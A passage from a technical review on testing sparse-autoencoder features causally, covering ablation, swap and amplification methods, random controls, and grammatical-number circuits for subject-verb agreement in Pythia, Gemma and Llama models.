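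$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\, v^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

All of these functions give the same outputs on both prompts, so any score calculated from the activations and outputs is also the same. But the effect of pushing the activation along $v$ depends on $t$ and can have any size and either sign. The same holds for more prompts whenever the average change made by the intervention includes a direction in which the observed activations do not vary. A category match gives even less information about $F$, because it compares activations with a grammatical label and not with the model's output.

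In their experiments, nearly all of the typical intervention lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. This is partly because they analysed prompts in groups of at most 11. The activations in a group that size can vary in at most ten directions, but they have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

The proof shows what the data leave open, but for a particular model the gradients are available. Guo and colleagues use them to explain how far an association is from the effect of an intervention. They fit a straight line that predicts the output from a feature's score, and multiply its slope by the average change that the intervention makes to that score. The result, $\rho$, is the effect one would expect from the association. They compare it with $\alpha$, the effect that the gradients predict, averaged over prompts. Their theorem splits the difference into three terms:

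$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

- The term $s$ arises when the output does not change in a straight line, so that the slope across prompts differs from the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.
- The term $c$ arises when other activations vary together with the feature but the intervention leaves them alone. In the paper's example, two coordinates always have the same value and the output depends only on the second. The line fitted to the first coordinate has a slope of 1, but changing that coordinate has no effect. Two plural features that are active on the same nouns would behave like this if the model used only one of them.
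- The term $e$ arises when the size of the change varies from prompt to prompt along with the model's sensitivity to it. It is zero if the intervention adds the same amount everywhere, but ablation removes whatever value the feature happens to have.

Association therefore predicts the first-order effect if the three terms are all zero or cancel out. The second term shows the connection to grammar most clearly. The line in the main analysis uses only the activations at the last token, so it would predict no effect from ablating a plural feature that is active only at the subject, even if the verb depends heavily on that feature.

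### How large the gap is in practice

Guo and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE layer per model. Their eleven tasks include capital cities, antonyms and subtraction, but no grammar. For features selected by FDFI, the effect predicted by the gradients was typically 3 to 5 per cent of the slope of the fitted line. When they made small changes to another set of features, the actual effects matched the gradients almost exactly.

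When an ablation had any effect, the gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, and the fitted line did so in 17 to 35 per cent. The line scored below chance because it often predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In a further analysis, Guo and colleagues largely removed this problem by averaging the activations over all tokens. The line still disagreed with the gradients about the direction in 16 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

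In the most relevant experiment, Guo and colleagues compared rules for choosing features. For each task, they used each rule to choose up to ten features, ablated those features together on prompts not used to choose them, and measured the absolute mean change in the answer's log-probability. The values below, in standard deviations within a task, are calculated from the averages and differences they report.

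| Model | Gradients | Mean difference | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.17 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The rank test is a Mann-Whitney test, whose basic statistic is Cliff's delta on a different scale. The features it selected had smaller effects than those selected by gradients in all 28 combinations of model and task. Mean difference did better than the rank test and matched gradients on Gemma-2-2B. One likely reason is that it favours features with large activations, and ablating those features changes more.

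It is uncertain how far this carries over to grammar. Guo and colleagues compared prompts on which the model gave the answer a high probability with prompts on which it gave the answer a low one, so even their mean difference and rank test used the model's output. Singular and plural nouns can be grouped without using that output. The gradient rule also favors features with large effects, whether or not those effects are selective.

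Gradients become less reliable as the intervention grows, as Solinsky and Pakhomov found. With very small changes, gradients identified the most influential FDFI-selected feature in nearly all of the 28 combinations. They identified it in 16 combinations when the change was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, and in only 5 when the change was five times that size. Random choice would be right in about 3.

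### What counts as a failed match

The failure rate, or the share of tested category matches that fail a causal test, depends on how researchers selected the features. In the sample from Jing and colleagues, 290 features had reached the top ten for at least one phenomenon, but GPT-4o accepted only 130 of them as real matches. Suppose 65 of the accepted features passed a causal test and none of the rejected ones did. The failure rate would be 50 per cent among the accepted matches and 78 per cent among all 290 features. A stricter cut-off for Cliff's delta can also lower the failure rate, if most of the weaker matches it removes would fail the test.

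Solinsky and Pakhomov tested every feature in Gemma's embedding layer and found three that passed the 0.2 threshold in at least one construction. More than 99.9 per cent failed, but this is not the failure rate for category matches, because the search included features that did not match grammatical number.

The number of features kept also affects the test result. If a researcher ablates 15 features together and only one has any effect, the group may pass, while separate tests would give 14 failures. Hardy and Padó also ablated only the top-ranked feature, and this still tended to affect grammatical sentences, so the unselective effects they found do not come only from combining 15 features.

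With few sentences, some features will match a category by chance. If 32,768 features had values unrelated to grammatical number and without ties, about 260 of them would perfectly separate five singular nouns from five plural ones. With ten of each, the expected number is less than one. Real features are inactive on most words, so many of their values would tie, making chance matches rarer. Chance matches usually fail the causal test and raise its failure rate. Testing the matched features on new sentences first would remove most of the chance matches.

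Re-using sentences has the opposite effect when features are selected by gradients or interventions. Some features are then selected because their effect happens to be large on those sentences, and a second test on the same sentences will repeat that result. Guo and colleagues avoid this by ablating on new prompts. Hardy and Padó split BLiMP 80/20 and use the larger part to decide how many features to keep. Solinsky and Pakhomov calculate Cliff's delta and the effect of the swap on the same sets of sentences, though with hundreds of pairs a high delta is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

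## Ablating, amplifying and swapping a feature

Every intervention in a causal test replaces the feature's activation $z_j$ at one or more tokens with a new value $z_j'$. The feature contributes $z_j d_j$ to the activation vector, so the replacement moves the vector along $d_j$:

$$h' = h + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

The later layers then compute the next-word probabilities from $h'$ instead of $h$.

### Choosing the new value

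Researchers choose the new value in four main ways:

- Zero ablation uses $z_j' = 0$, which gives $h' = h - z_j d_j$.
- Mean ablation uses the feature's average over a set of sentences, which gives $h' = h + (\bar{z}_j - z_j)\,d_j$.
- A swap uses the feature's value in the other member of the pair, which gives $h' = h + (z_j^{\text{other}} - z_j)\,d_j$.
- Amplification uses a value $\alpha$ above the present one, which gives $h' = h + (\alpha - z_j)\,d_j$.

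The formula for amplification follows *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which clamps the feature to $\alpha$, so that it has the same value on every input. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, add a fixed amount $c$ instead:

$$h' = h + c\,\frac{d_j}{\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

They also use negative values of $c$. Ablation stops when the feature reaches zero, but subtracting a fixed amount can push the vector further, as if the feature had a negative activation.

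Suppose that a plural feature has the value 4 on "dogs" and 0.5 on "dog", and that its mean over equal numbers of both is 2.25. The four interventions then change it by these amounts:

| Intervention | Change on "dogs" | Change on "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −4 | −0.5 |
| Mean ablation | −1.75 | +1.75 |
| Swap | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| Amplification to 12 | +8 | +11.5 |

Zero ablation hardly changes anything on "dog", so only the plural sentences test the feature. Mean ablation moves the feature's activation on both nouns towards the middle, half as far as the swap does. It also depends on which sentences are averaged. If they were all plural, the mean would be 4 and the ablation would leave "dogs" unchanged.

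When Marks and colleagues evaluate groups of features on agreement, they set ablated features to their mean at each token position, because a feature's usual value on the subject noun may differ from its value on a later preposition. For single texts instead of pairs, they set them to zero.

### What each intervention can show

Ablation shows whether the model's preference in the tested sentences depends on the feature, but not whether the feature distinguishes singular from plural. For example, a feature might have the value 3 on every noun, singular or plural. Removing it might weaken agreement because the model no longer recognises the subject as a noun. Swapping its values between the two sentences would have no effect, because the value is the same in both.

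A swap therefore tests whether the feature carries the contrast. Marks and colleagues call the resulting change an indirect effect. For the prefix "The teacher", with the feature's value taken from "The teachers", it is:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z_j = z_j^{\text{other}}) - m(x), \qquad m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

If $m$ rises from −2 to −0.5, the indirect effect is 1.5. This equals the log odds-ratio from CausalGym, because the margin for the correct verb "is" falls by the same 1.5.

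Amplifying a feature shows only that the model can respond to it. For example, feature 961 in Pythia-70m promotes plural verbs when set high, but it normally follows the wrong noun. A swap that raises a plural feature in a singular sentence is a better test, because it uses the value the feature has in the matching plural sentence.

### Tokens and layers

Solinsky and Pakhomov change a feature at one token, usually the subject noun or the last word before the verb. A change at the subject can affect the predicted verb only if attention later carries it to the last token. A change at the last token does not need this step, so it can show that a feature promotes plural verbs without showing how the model determined the subject's number.

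Zhang and colleagues swap features at every token of the prefix except the start marker and the last token. In "The teacher near the cars", for example, "cars" keeps its own activation at the layer where they intervene, so the swap can affect the verb only through attention in later layers.

Changing a feature at only one token can miss its effect if the feature is active at several. When the main subject is plural, feature 429 in Pythia-70m's fifth layer is active throughout a following relative clause. Ablating it at one token leaves its activations at the others, and attention in the next layer can still use them.

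The choice of layer matters because number information moves from the subject noun to other tokens, as Lasri and colleagues found in BERT. A null result in a late layer therefore doesn't rule out an effect in an earlier one.

What an intervention tests also depends on whether the SAE was trained on the residual stream or on what one part of a layer adds to it. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained theirs on the additions. When they lower feature 134 in the output of the first layer's multilayer perceptron, the number information from the word embedding remains in the stream. The intervention tests what the perceptron adds to that information, and the model may not need that addition.

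Swapping a feature at the subject measures its effect on the verb through all routes combined. To separate the routes, Solinsky and Pakhomov repeat the swap while holding the features in between at their normal values. If the link between two features then falls below 0.2, they treat it as indirect and remove the direct connection from their diagram.

### One feature or a group

Testing features one at a time can miss those that substitute for each other. Suppose two plural features each have the value 4, and the margin rises with their sum until the sum reaches 4, then stays flat. Ablating either feature alone doesn't change the margin, because the other still supplies 4, but ablating both removes the preference.

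Some features in Pythia-70m are similar enough for this to be a concern. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that the plural-noun features 134 and 829 had nearly the same connections to later features, and that two plural-verb features in the last layer were always active together. They suspect that the SAE split what should have been single features.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen show that suppressing several features together can have a very different effect from suppressing each one alone, though their features concern tone and topic instead of grammar. In the chat model Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, they chose three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting 500 units of any one of them left answers to unrelated requests intact. When they subtracted 500 units of all three, a recipe for tomato soup kept its layout but listed "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

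Changing a group of features also makes a larger total change than changing one feature by the same amount. Three directions of length 1 at right angles to each other add up to a vector of length √3, about 1.73. The three Qwen features overlap slightly, so their sum has a length of 1.91, and changing each by 500 units is about as large as changing one by 955. A comparable change, subtracting 1,000 units of the philosophy feature alone, also damaged the text, but it produced placeholders in 1 of 90 answers, compared with 7 of 72 for the group. The confidence intervals for these rates overlap slightly, so the rates are not clearly different.

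### Keeping or dropping the reconstruction error

The formulas above change one feature and leave the reconstruction error in place. Some experiments instead replace the whole activation with the SAE's output. Writing $\epsilon = h - \hat{h}$ for the error, this gives:

$$h' = \hat{h} + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j = h - \epsilon + (z_j' - z_j)\,d_j$$

Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction changes the feature and also drops the error $\epsilon$, which may do more harm than the change to the feature. The right baseline is therefore a run on the unmodified reconstruction $\hat{h}$, not the original model. Even with that baseline, the test is weak if dropping the error has already destroyed most of the model's preference for the grammatical sentence.

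Marks and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference survives when they keep only a chosen set of features and errors, $C$, and set everything else to its mean. Their score is:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\varnothing)$ is the average preference with everything set to its mean, and $m(\text{full})$ is the preference of the unmodified model. A score of 1 means the chosen set reproduces the full preference. Dropping the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score it could reach. Dropping the errors for the attention and perceptron outputs did less damage.

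Keeping the error $\epsilon$ avoids this damage, but may also preserve information about grammatical number that no SAE feature captures. A feature can then appear unnecessary because the same information remains in $\epsilon$.

Zhang and colleagues keep the error but use only sentences that the SAE reconstructs well. Replacing the activations with their reconstructions must leave the most likely next token unchanged and barely alter the other probabilities. The model must also choose the right verb in both sentences of a pair. For Gemma-2-9B-it, only 337 of 1,984 candidate pairs met these conditions, so the results come from a favourable selection of sentences.

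### How much of the gap a swap closes

A margin change of 1.5 is large if the two sentences differ by 2 and modest if they differ by 8. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore divide the effect of a swap by the difference between the two unmodified sentences. Let $B_{\text{sg}}$ and $B_{\text{pl}}$ be the scores of the singular and plural sentences on their 367-verb measure, and let $B_{\text{pl}\to\text{sg}}$ be the score of the plural sentence after it receives the feature's singular value. The share of the gap closed is:

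$$\text{share}_{\text{sg}} = \frac{B_{\text{pl}\to\text{sg}} - B_{\text{pl}}}{B_{\text{sg}} - B_{\text{pl}}}$$

Suppose the plural sentence scores −2 and the singular one +2. If the swap raises the plural sentence to +1, it closes 3 of the 4 units between them, a share of 0.75. The share in the other direction needs a separate calculation. If the singular sentence falls from +2 to +1 when it receives the plural sentence's feature value, the share is only 0.25.

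The same formula works when the outcome is another feature. In sentences with a relative clause, setting feature 134 on the subject noun to its value in the singular sentence moved feature 966, a plural-verb feature at the last token, an average of 0.75 of the way to its own value in the singular sentence.

A share can exceed 1. In Gemma-2-2b, lowering one plural feature on subjects inside a relative clause gave a share of 1.10. With the feature lowered, the model favoured singular verbs slightly more on the plural sentences than it did on the singular ones.

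The shares of different features are not additive. In Pythia-70m's embedding layer, eight features have shares between 0.20 and 0.64 that total 3.6 for sentences with a relative clause. Together the features cannot explain more than the whole difference, so their effects must overlap, or the penalties in the verb score must account for part of them.

The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. A shift of 0.3 gives a share of 0.1 if the sentences differ by 3, and a share of 3 if they differ by 0.1. Solinsky and Pakhomov average the shares over all pairs, and report that scores are usually 2 to 3 for easy sentences but close to zero for those with a distracting noun. A few difficult pairs could therefore strongly affect the average share, so it helps to report the average shift as well.

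### Random controls

The clearest case for a random control comes from a failed experiment. To make a verb agree with a distant subject, the model must use attention to find that subject. Attention compares a query vector at the last token with a key vector at each earlier token, and copies more from tokens where the two match well. Solinsky and Pakhomov expected these vectors to contain a feature that marks the subject.

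The researchers chose an attention head, one of several parallel units in an attention layer, that carried 56 per cent of the effect of feature 134 on feature 966. They had trained an SAE with 1,024 features on that head's queries and keys. They removed each of these features in turn from the query vector at the last token and measured how much of the link between 134 and 966 remained. Removing any one of 113 features (11.04 per cent) weakened the link by more than half.

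As a control, Solinsky and Pakhomov repeated the experiment with 1,024 random vectors, and 119 of them (11.62 per cent) weakened the link just as much. The SAE's features did no better than these arbitrary changes to the query vector, and Solinsky and Pakhomov stopped using SAEs for queries and keys. The result doesn't prove that all 113 features are irrelevant to how the model finds its subject, but this test cannot pick out any that matter.

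Ablating a randomly chosen SAE feature is a weak control because most features are inactive on any given token, so the ablation usually changes nothing. A fair comparison uses features that are active on the same tokens, or random vectors of the same length as the tested change.

In Gemma-2-2B-it, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared adding three features with adding random directions of the same total length. Adding 200 units of each feature made 58.3 per cent of the answers to unrelated requests degenerate, mostly into repetition, while the random directions did so in only 1.7 per cent. In Qwen, they compared their three features with five other groups of three active features. None of the other groups produced the placeholder text, but by the ordinary check all five produced more degenerate output, in 8 to 54 per cent of the answers compared with 4 per cent for the original group. Whether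 a group stands out from its controls can therefore depend on which kind of change the researcher counts.

Tests of grammatical features should measure the change in the preference margin, which is how strongly the model prefers one verb form over the other. Zhang and colleagues compared six agreement features in a Gemma model with one random group of six. They weakened the swap of the agreement features until it changed the overall next-word probabilities as little as the random group did, and achieved this match on 25 of 34 inputs. The agreement features then shifted the preference margin by 0.730 on average, and the random ones shifted it by 0.098. Neither group reversed the model's choice of verb at this low strength, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the features are specific at full strength.

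### Matching the strength of two interventions

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues examine what "the same strength" should mean. An SAE's encoder gives one set of activations for a vector, but other sets can rebuild that vector from the same features at least as well. They therefore recalculated the activations by least squares, using only the features that the encoder had made active and allowing no negative values. For a group of features $G$, the change at token $t$ is:

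$$v_t = D_G\,(z_t^{\text{other}} - z_t)_G$$

The encoder's activations and the recalculated ones give slightly different changes $v_t$, and so different effects on the grammar. Zhang and colleagues rescaled the recalculated change to the same strength as the encoder's and compared the effects again to find out how much of the difference came from strength alone.

The agreement pairs vary the subject's number, keep a second noun in a prepositional phrase constant, and compare "is" with "are". Each pair gives two inputs, one for each direction of the swap. The gender pairs have the form "The male/female [occupation] beside the [object] could admire/hurt", and the model chooses between "himself" and "herself". The experiments use two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, with groups of 6 or 12 features.

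There are several ways to match strength:

- Norm matching multiplies the whole change by one number, so that its total length over all tokens equals that of the encoder's change. If the lengths are 10 and 8, the multiplier is 1.25.
- Positionwise norm matching does this separately at each token.
- Output matching searches for a multiplier between 0 and 2 that makes the next-word probabilities move equally far from those of the unmodified model.

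For output matching they measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where $p$ gives the probabilities before the intervention and $q$ those after it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w) \ln \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

On 304 new agreement inputs for Llama, the effects still differed from the encoder's by 0.181 on average after norm matching, but by only 0.021 after output matching. The encoder's swap reversed the choice of verb in 175 cases. Norm matching lost 11 of these reversals and added one, while output matching left every choice unchanged. The swap therefore reversed the preference in 58 per cent of cases with the encoder's activations or with output matching, and in 54 per cent with norm matching.

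These differences are small compared with the effects themselves. In an earlier set of 188 Llama inputs, the typical effect was 3.3. Norm matching left an average difference of 0.160 on that set, compared with about 0.166 without rescaling (inferred from the reported figures), so it barely reduced the difference.

Output matching has a built-in advantage, because two interventions that only shift probability between "is" and "are" must have the same effect on the margin if they shift it in the same direction and have the same divergence. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the matching without the two answer words. On the new Llama inputs, the average difference rose only from 0.021 to 0.029, though two reversals were lost. Other verbs such as "was" and "were" remain in the comparison, so it may still contain information about number.

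The methods ranked differently on the gender pairs. On the 24 inputs where all three methods succeeded, the average difference was 0.012 with positionwise matching, 0.047 with output matching and 0.085 with norm matching. This sample is too small for a confidence interval. The recalculated changes pointed in almost the same direction as the encoder's but distributed their length differently over the tokens, a difference that positionwise matching corrects. When Zhang and colleagues excluded "himself" and "herself" from output matching, the results became worse than with no rescaling, and the average difference on 40 inputs grew from 0.089 to 0.139.

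They also constructed activations that rebuild the vector at least as well as the encoder's and give a change of the same length at every token, but in a different direction. In Gemma-2-9B-it, on the 478 of 504 inputs where output matching later succeeded, the effects of these changes differed from the encoder's by 0.752 on average, and 77 verb choices differed. After output matching, the average difference was 0.028, and 8 verb choices differed. Two interventions on the same features, with changes of the same length, can therefore differ in whether they flip the verb.

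None of these comparisons shows that the encoder's activations are correct. Output matching also uses the model's answer on the sentence being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. Researchers who compare a feature with its random control in a grammatical test should therefore state which quantity they matched and whether the result holds when they match a different one.

### Amplification beyond the usual range

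Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a Qwen feature over a wide range. The feature activated most strongly on text such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which suggests the label "AI disclaimer". They asked the model questions about its identity, added different amounts of the feature at every token, and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

| Amount added | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
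|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the disclaimers disappeared and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. This should not happen if the feature simply promotes disclaimers. A researcher who tested only −1000 would have concluded that the label was right, because removing the feature's direction also removed the disclaimers.

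Part of this change is damage to the text. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers were varied and free of repeated phrases, compared with 89 at zero, although a standard repetition check flagged none of them. The effect was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B-it, where subtracting 200 units of a similar feature lowered the share of answers with disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent. Every answer now used "we" for the speaker, and 89 per cent of answers were still intact.

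Such reversals don't appear to be common. Another Qwen feature behaved almost as expected from its label over the whole range. A third seemed to reverse at +1000, but 89 per cent of those answers were loops or strings of unrelated words. A search of the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent reversals, partly because the text was usually already incoherent at the point where the tone changed.

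The amounts in this study are relative to the length of the whole activation vector (about 1,577 at the prompt's tokens), not to each feature's values in ordinary text. A grammatical test should use the feature's own range. If a plural feature never exceeds 6 on real nouns, setting it to 50 gives very little evidence of how the model normally works, though setting it to 6 may give some.

The preference margin between two verb forms stays the same when both become less likely by the same factor, so it does not show whether amplifying a feature has broken the model's predictions. Researchers who amplify a feature also need to report the total probability of the two forms.

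A swap avoids extreme values of the feature itself, but it can still produce an unusual combination of feature values. The vector for "dogs" with one feature at its singular value may not resemble the vector of any real noun. Rescaling adds to this problem. When Zhang and colleagues extended their search for matching outputs in the constructed cases, the additional matches typically needed multipliers of 2.3 to 3.0, and they warn that such changes may push activations outside their usual range.

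### A checklist for a pass

A category match passes the causal test if the intervention meets all five of these conditions:

1. The preference moves in the predicted direction. Lowering a plural feature in a plural sentence should favour singular verbs, and raising it in a singular sentence should favour plural ones. The two effects need not be equally large, but both should be reported.
2. The effect is larger than that of many random features or directions that change the activation by the same amount. If it isn't, the model may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that point.
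3. The effect is selective. The verb should follow the subject's number and not the attractor's, while the overall probability of verbs and the model's choice of tense stay roughly the same. A feature that fails here may matter to the model without being specific to number.
4. The feature stays within its normal range, and in unmodified sentences its values for singular and plural subjects hardly overlap at the token where it is changed. Solinsky and Pakhomov added this check after feature 961 had passed their other tests.
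5. The effect holds for nouns, verbs and constructions that played no part in choosing the feature. If it holds only for "is" and "are", or only after a relative clause, the feature has passed for that case alone.

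## Number features in subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues started from the model's choice of verb and worked back to the features that affected it. They treated each SAE feature and reconstruction error at each token as a node, and estimated how much swapping each node's value between "The teacher" and "The teachers" would change the model's preference between verbs. They call the nodes with effects above a threshold, and the links between them, a sparse feature circuit. They labelled the nodes only after selecting them. This procedure shows what kinds of features affect agreement, but not how many of the features that match grammatical number affect it.

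A single gradient underestimated the effects of nodes in the first layer's perceptron and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the feature's two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left(z_j^{\text{other}} - z_j\right)\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{\alpha}\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\alpha z_j + (1-\alpha) z_j^{\text{other}}}, \qquad \alpha = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$$

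In the earlier example with $M = 3\tanh(z)$, setting the feature from 3 to 0 lowers the margin by 2.99. A single gradient predicts a drop of only 0.09, while the ten-point average predicts a drop of 3.43.

Marks and colleagues examined circuits by hand for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees". These circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia-70m and 223 in Gemma-2-2B. In both, early features respond to the number of the subject noun, and late features promote singular or plural verbs. Number information reaches the late features by two routes. One goes directly from the subject's number to the matching verb forms. The other uses features that detect where a relative clause or prepositional phrase begins and ends, and carries the number to the end of that clause or phrase. Gemma also has features that follow the number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends.

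Marks and colleagues kept these circuits small so they could label every node. Each circuit reproduces only about a fifth of the model's preference (a faithfulness of 0.21). The circuits for subjects followed by a prepositional phrase were largely the same, but those for simple sentences and for subjects inside a relative clause overlapped less.

### Features compared with neurons

Larger circuits reproduce much more of the preference. Marks and colleagues compared them with circuits of neurons, which they found by the same method:

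| | Pythia-70m | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and errors needed for more than half the preference | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed for half the preference | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Features whose ablation removes the preference | a few | a few |
| Neurons whose ablation removes the preference | hundreds | thousands |

The upper half of the table shows faithfulness. The lower half shows completeness, which is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit and should be close to zero. The faithfulness comparison gives the features an advantage, because one error node is a vector and one neuron is a single number. The completeness result is harder to dismiss, because ablating a few features removed the preference even when all the errors stayed in place. The errors alone therefore did not carry enough number information to choose the verb.

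Later work weakens the case against neurons. Relevance Patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the ordinary gradient with that of a simplified model. For each input, the simplified model replaces every nonlinear step with multiplication by a fixed number, the ratio of the step's output to its input in the forward run. In the tanh example, this ratio is 2.99/3, so RelP correctly predicts a drop of exactly 2.99. With several interacting inputs, the prediction would only be approximate, but RelP needs just one backward pass.

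Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used RelP to study agreement in Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model. Ranking all perceptron neurons at one token took about 40 seconds with RelP and about two minutes with integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. These neurons are units inside the perceptron, immediately after its nonlinear function, whereas Marks and colleagues counted entries of the vectors that the SAEs decompose. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, which found that circuits of such units can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. The large gap in the table may therefore depend on which neurons one counts and how one ranks them.

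The final circuit in Pythia-1b has 18 neurons and one attention head, out of about 115,000 neurons at the layers and tokens that Yao and colleagues considered. Ten neurons act at the subject and eight at the last token, and the head carries grammatical number from the subject to the last token. On sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", setting the circuit to its average values lowers the mean preference margin by 78 per cent, from 3.48 to 0.76. Using its values from the sentence with the other subject moves the margin to −2.29, which is 83 per cent of the way to that sentence's margin of −3.48.

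This circuit also works on sentences that Yao and colleagues did not use to build it. In 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the swap closed 82 per cent of the gap. An adverb such as "often" before the verb reduced this to 42 per cent, perhaps because the eight neurons at the last token work only directly after a noun phrase. Five of these neurons lower the margin for the correct verb, and ablating all five raised it by about a quarter. Yao and colleagues added some neurons by hand and then pruned the set, so a smaller or stronger circuit may exist.

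### From plural nouns to verb forms

Solinsky and Pakhomov identify individual features in Pythia-70m and follow the path from the subject noun to the verb. The path starts in the embedding, the vector that each token has before the first layer, where several features mark plural nouns. The first layer's perceptron works on these vectors before attention has moved any information between tokens, so its plural features, such as feature 134, also depend only on the noun.

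In "The dogs that the woman sees", attention in the last layer copies number information directly from "dogs" to "sees", where it activates feature 966, which promotes plural verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on the value vectors, which hold the content that each attention head copies. For sentences of this type, a single value feature accounted for more than half the effect in 54 to 55 per cent of the important links between features.

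The final step uses the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each possible next token. An SAE trained on these vectors has a feature, number 3016, that favours singular verbs such as "delivers", "learns" and "is". Another, number 2871, favours plural verbs such as "refer", "generate" and "are", and even French "sont". A plural subject affects the verb mainly by suppressing the singular feature, which otherwise selects singular verbs by default, and less by promoting the plural feature. Finding out what activates the singular feature would require comparing these prompts with others in which no verb should come next.

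A second route passes through the word after the subject, here "that". Two features in the third layer's attention output compete there, 1119 for singular subjects and 4007 for plural ones. Feature 1119 inhibits feature 429, a last-token feature that promotes plural verbs. A plural subject suppresses 1119, which removes this inhibition. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not find any longer chains, even in sentences with an 11-token prefix. All the important features were on the subject, the word after it or the last token.

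The same two routes appear in the other studies. Marks and colleagues found a direct route in Pythia-70m and one that depends on the start of the following phrase, although they trained their own SAEs. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues found that the main attention head reads number from the subject and, about half as strongly, from the preposition after it. It gets almost no number information from "the" before either noun. This result does not depend on an SAE, so the second route is unlikely to be an artifact of how SAEs divide up the activations.

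If the subject is inside a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers", it is the last token before the verb, so the model does not need attention to carry its number forward. However, the second route can interfere. After a plural noun, the model copies feature 429 onto all the tokens of the following clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but 429 still promotes a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed feature 429 from the last token, the preference for singular verbs increased and much of the distraction disappeared. They think "The lawyers that the minister" misleads the model more than "The lawyer that the ministers" because the singular counterpart of this route is weaker.

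### The leading embedding features

To compare models, Solinsky and Pakhomov also trained SAEs on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. The table gives the share of the singular-plural gap in their 367-verb score that each model's leading feature closes. "Removing" means lowering the feature in a plural sentence to its value in the singular partner, and "adding" means raising it in the singular sentence.

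| Feature | Construction | Removing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, 97 | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b, 533 | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b, 440 | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
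| | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

In the full results, 14 of the 15 embedding features that passed the cut-off of 0.2 in at least one construction have higher values on plural nouns. The exception, feature 5548 in Llama, marks singular nouns and passed only for subjects inside a relative clause.

The second asymmetry is between removing a feature and adding it. Removing had the larger effect in all 29 results for Pythia and Gemma. Feature 440 is the only reason Llama is usually described as the exception. For Llama's other plural features, removing still had a slightly larger effect than adding, for example 0.21 compared with 0.15 for feature 936.

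The number of features that pass therefore depends on the direction of the swap. In Pythia-70m, on sentences with a relative clause after the subject, eight features reach 0.2 when removed, but only feature 97 does when added. For subjects inside the clause, seven pass when removed and none when added. Someone who tested only singular sentences would have concluded that nearly all these plural features have no effect on the verb.

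Gemma has three effective embedding features and Llama four, compared with eight in Pythia-70m. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a sign that larger models represent number more simply, but it could also reflect how the SAEs divide the embeddings. Feature 1173 in Pythia-70m is strongest on words for objects, such as "lamps", whereas the subjects in the example sentences are mostly people. Even so, removing this feature closes 0.53 of the gap across a relative clause, the same as removing feature 108, which mostly marks people.

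One explanation is that the features share a common plural component. Solinsky and Pakhomov define a feature's value as the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the vectors of "dogs" and "dog", $d_j$ for the feature's direction, with length 1, and $\theta_j$ for the angle between them. If the swaps use this definition, swapping feature $j$ changes the vector by

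$$(\Delta \cdot d_j)\, d_j,$$

and this change covers a fraction $\cos^2\theta_j$ of the distance from one noun to the other along $\Delta$. With an angle of 45 degrees, the fraction is one half. Eight features at that angle would each transfer half of the difference, for a total of 4, because each of them transfers much of the same component. Pythia's eight features add up to a similar total. They may therefore be eight versions of much the same plural direction instead of eight mechanisms.

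### Why removing can do more than adding

Overlap between features does not explain the second asymmetry, in which removing a feature closes more of the gap than adding it. If the verb preference changed linearly with the plural signal, removing and adding would close equal shares. Removing has the larger effect if the preference is most sensitive to the plural signal when that signal is nearly complete.

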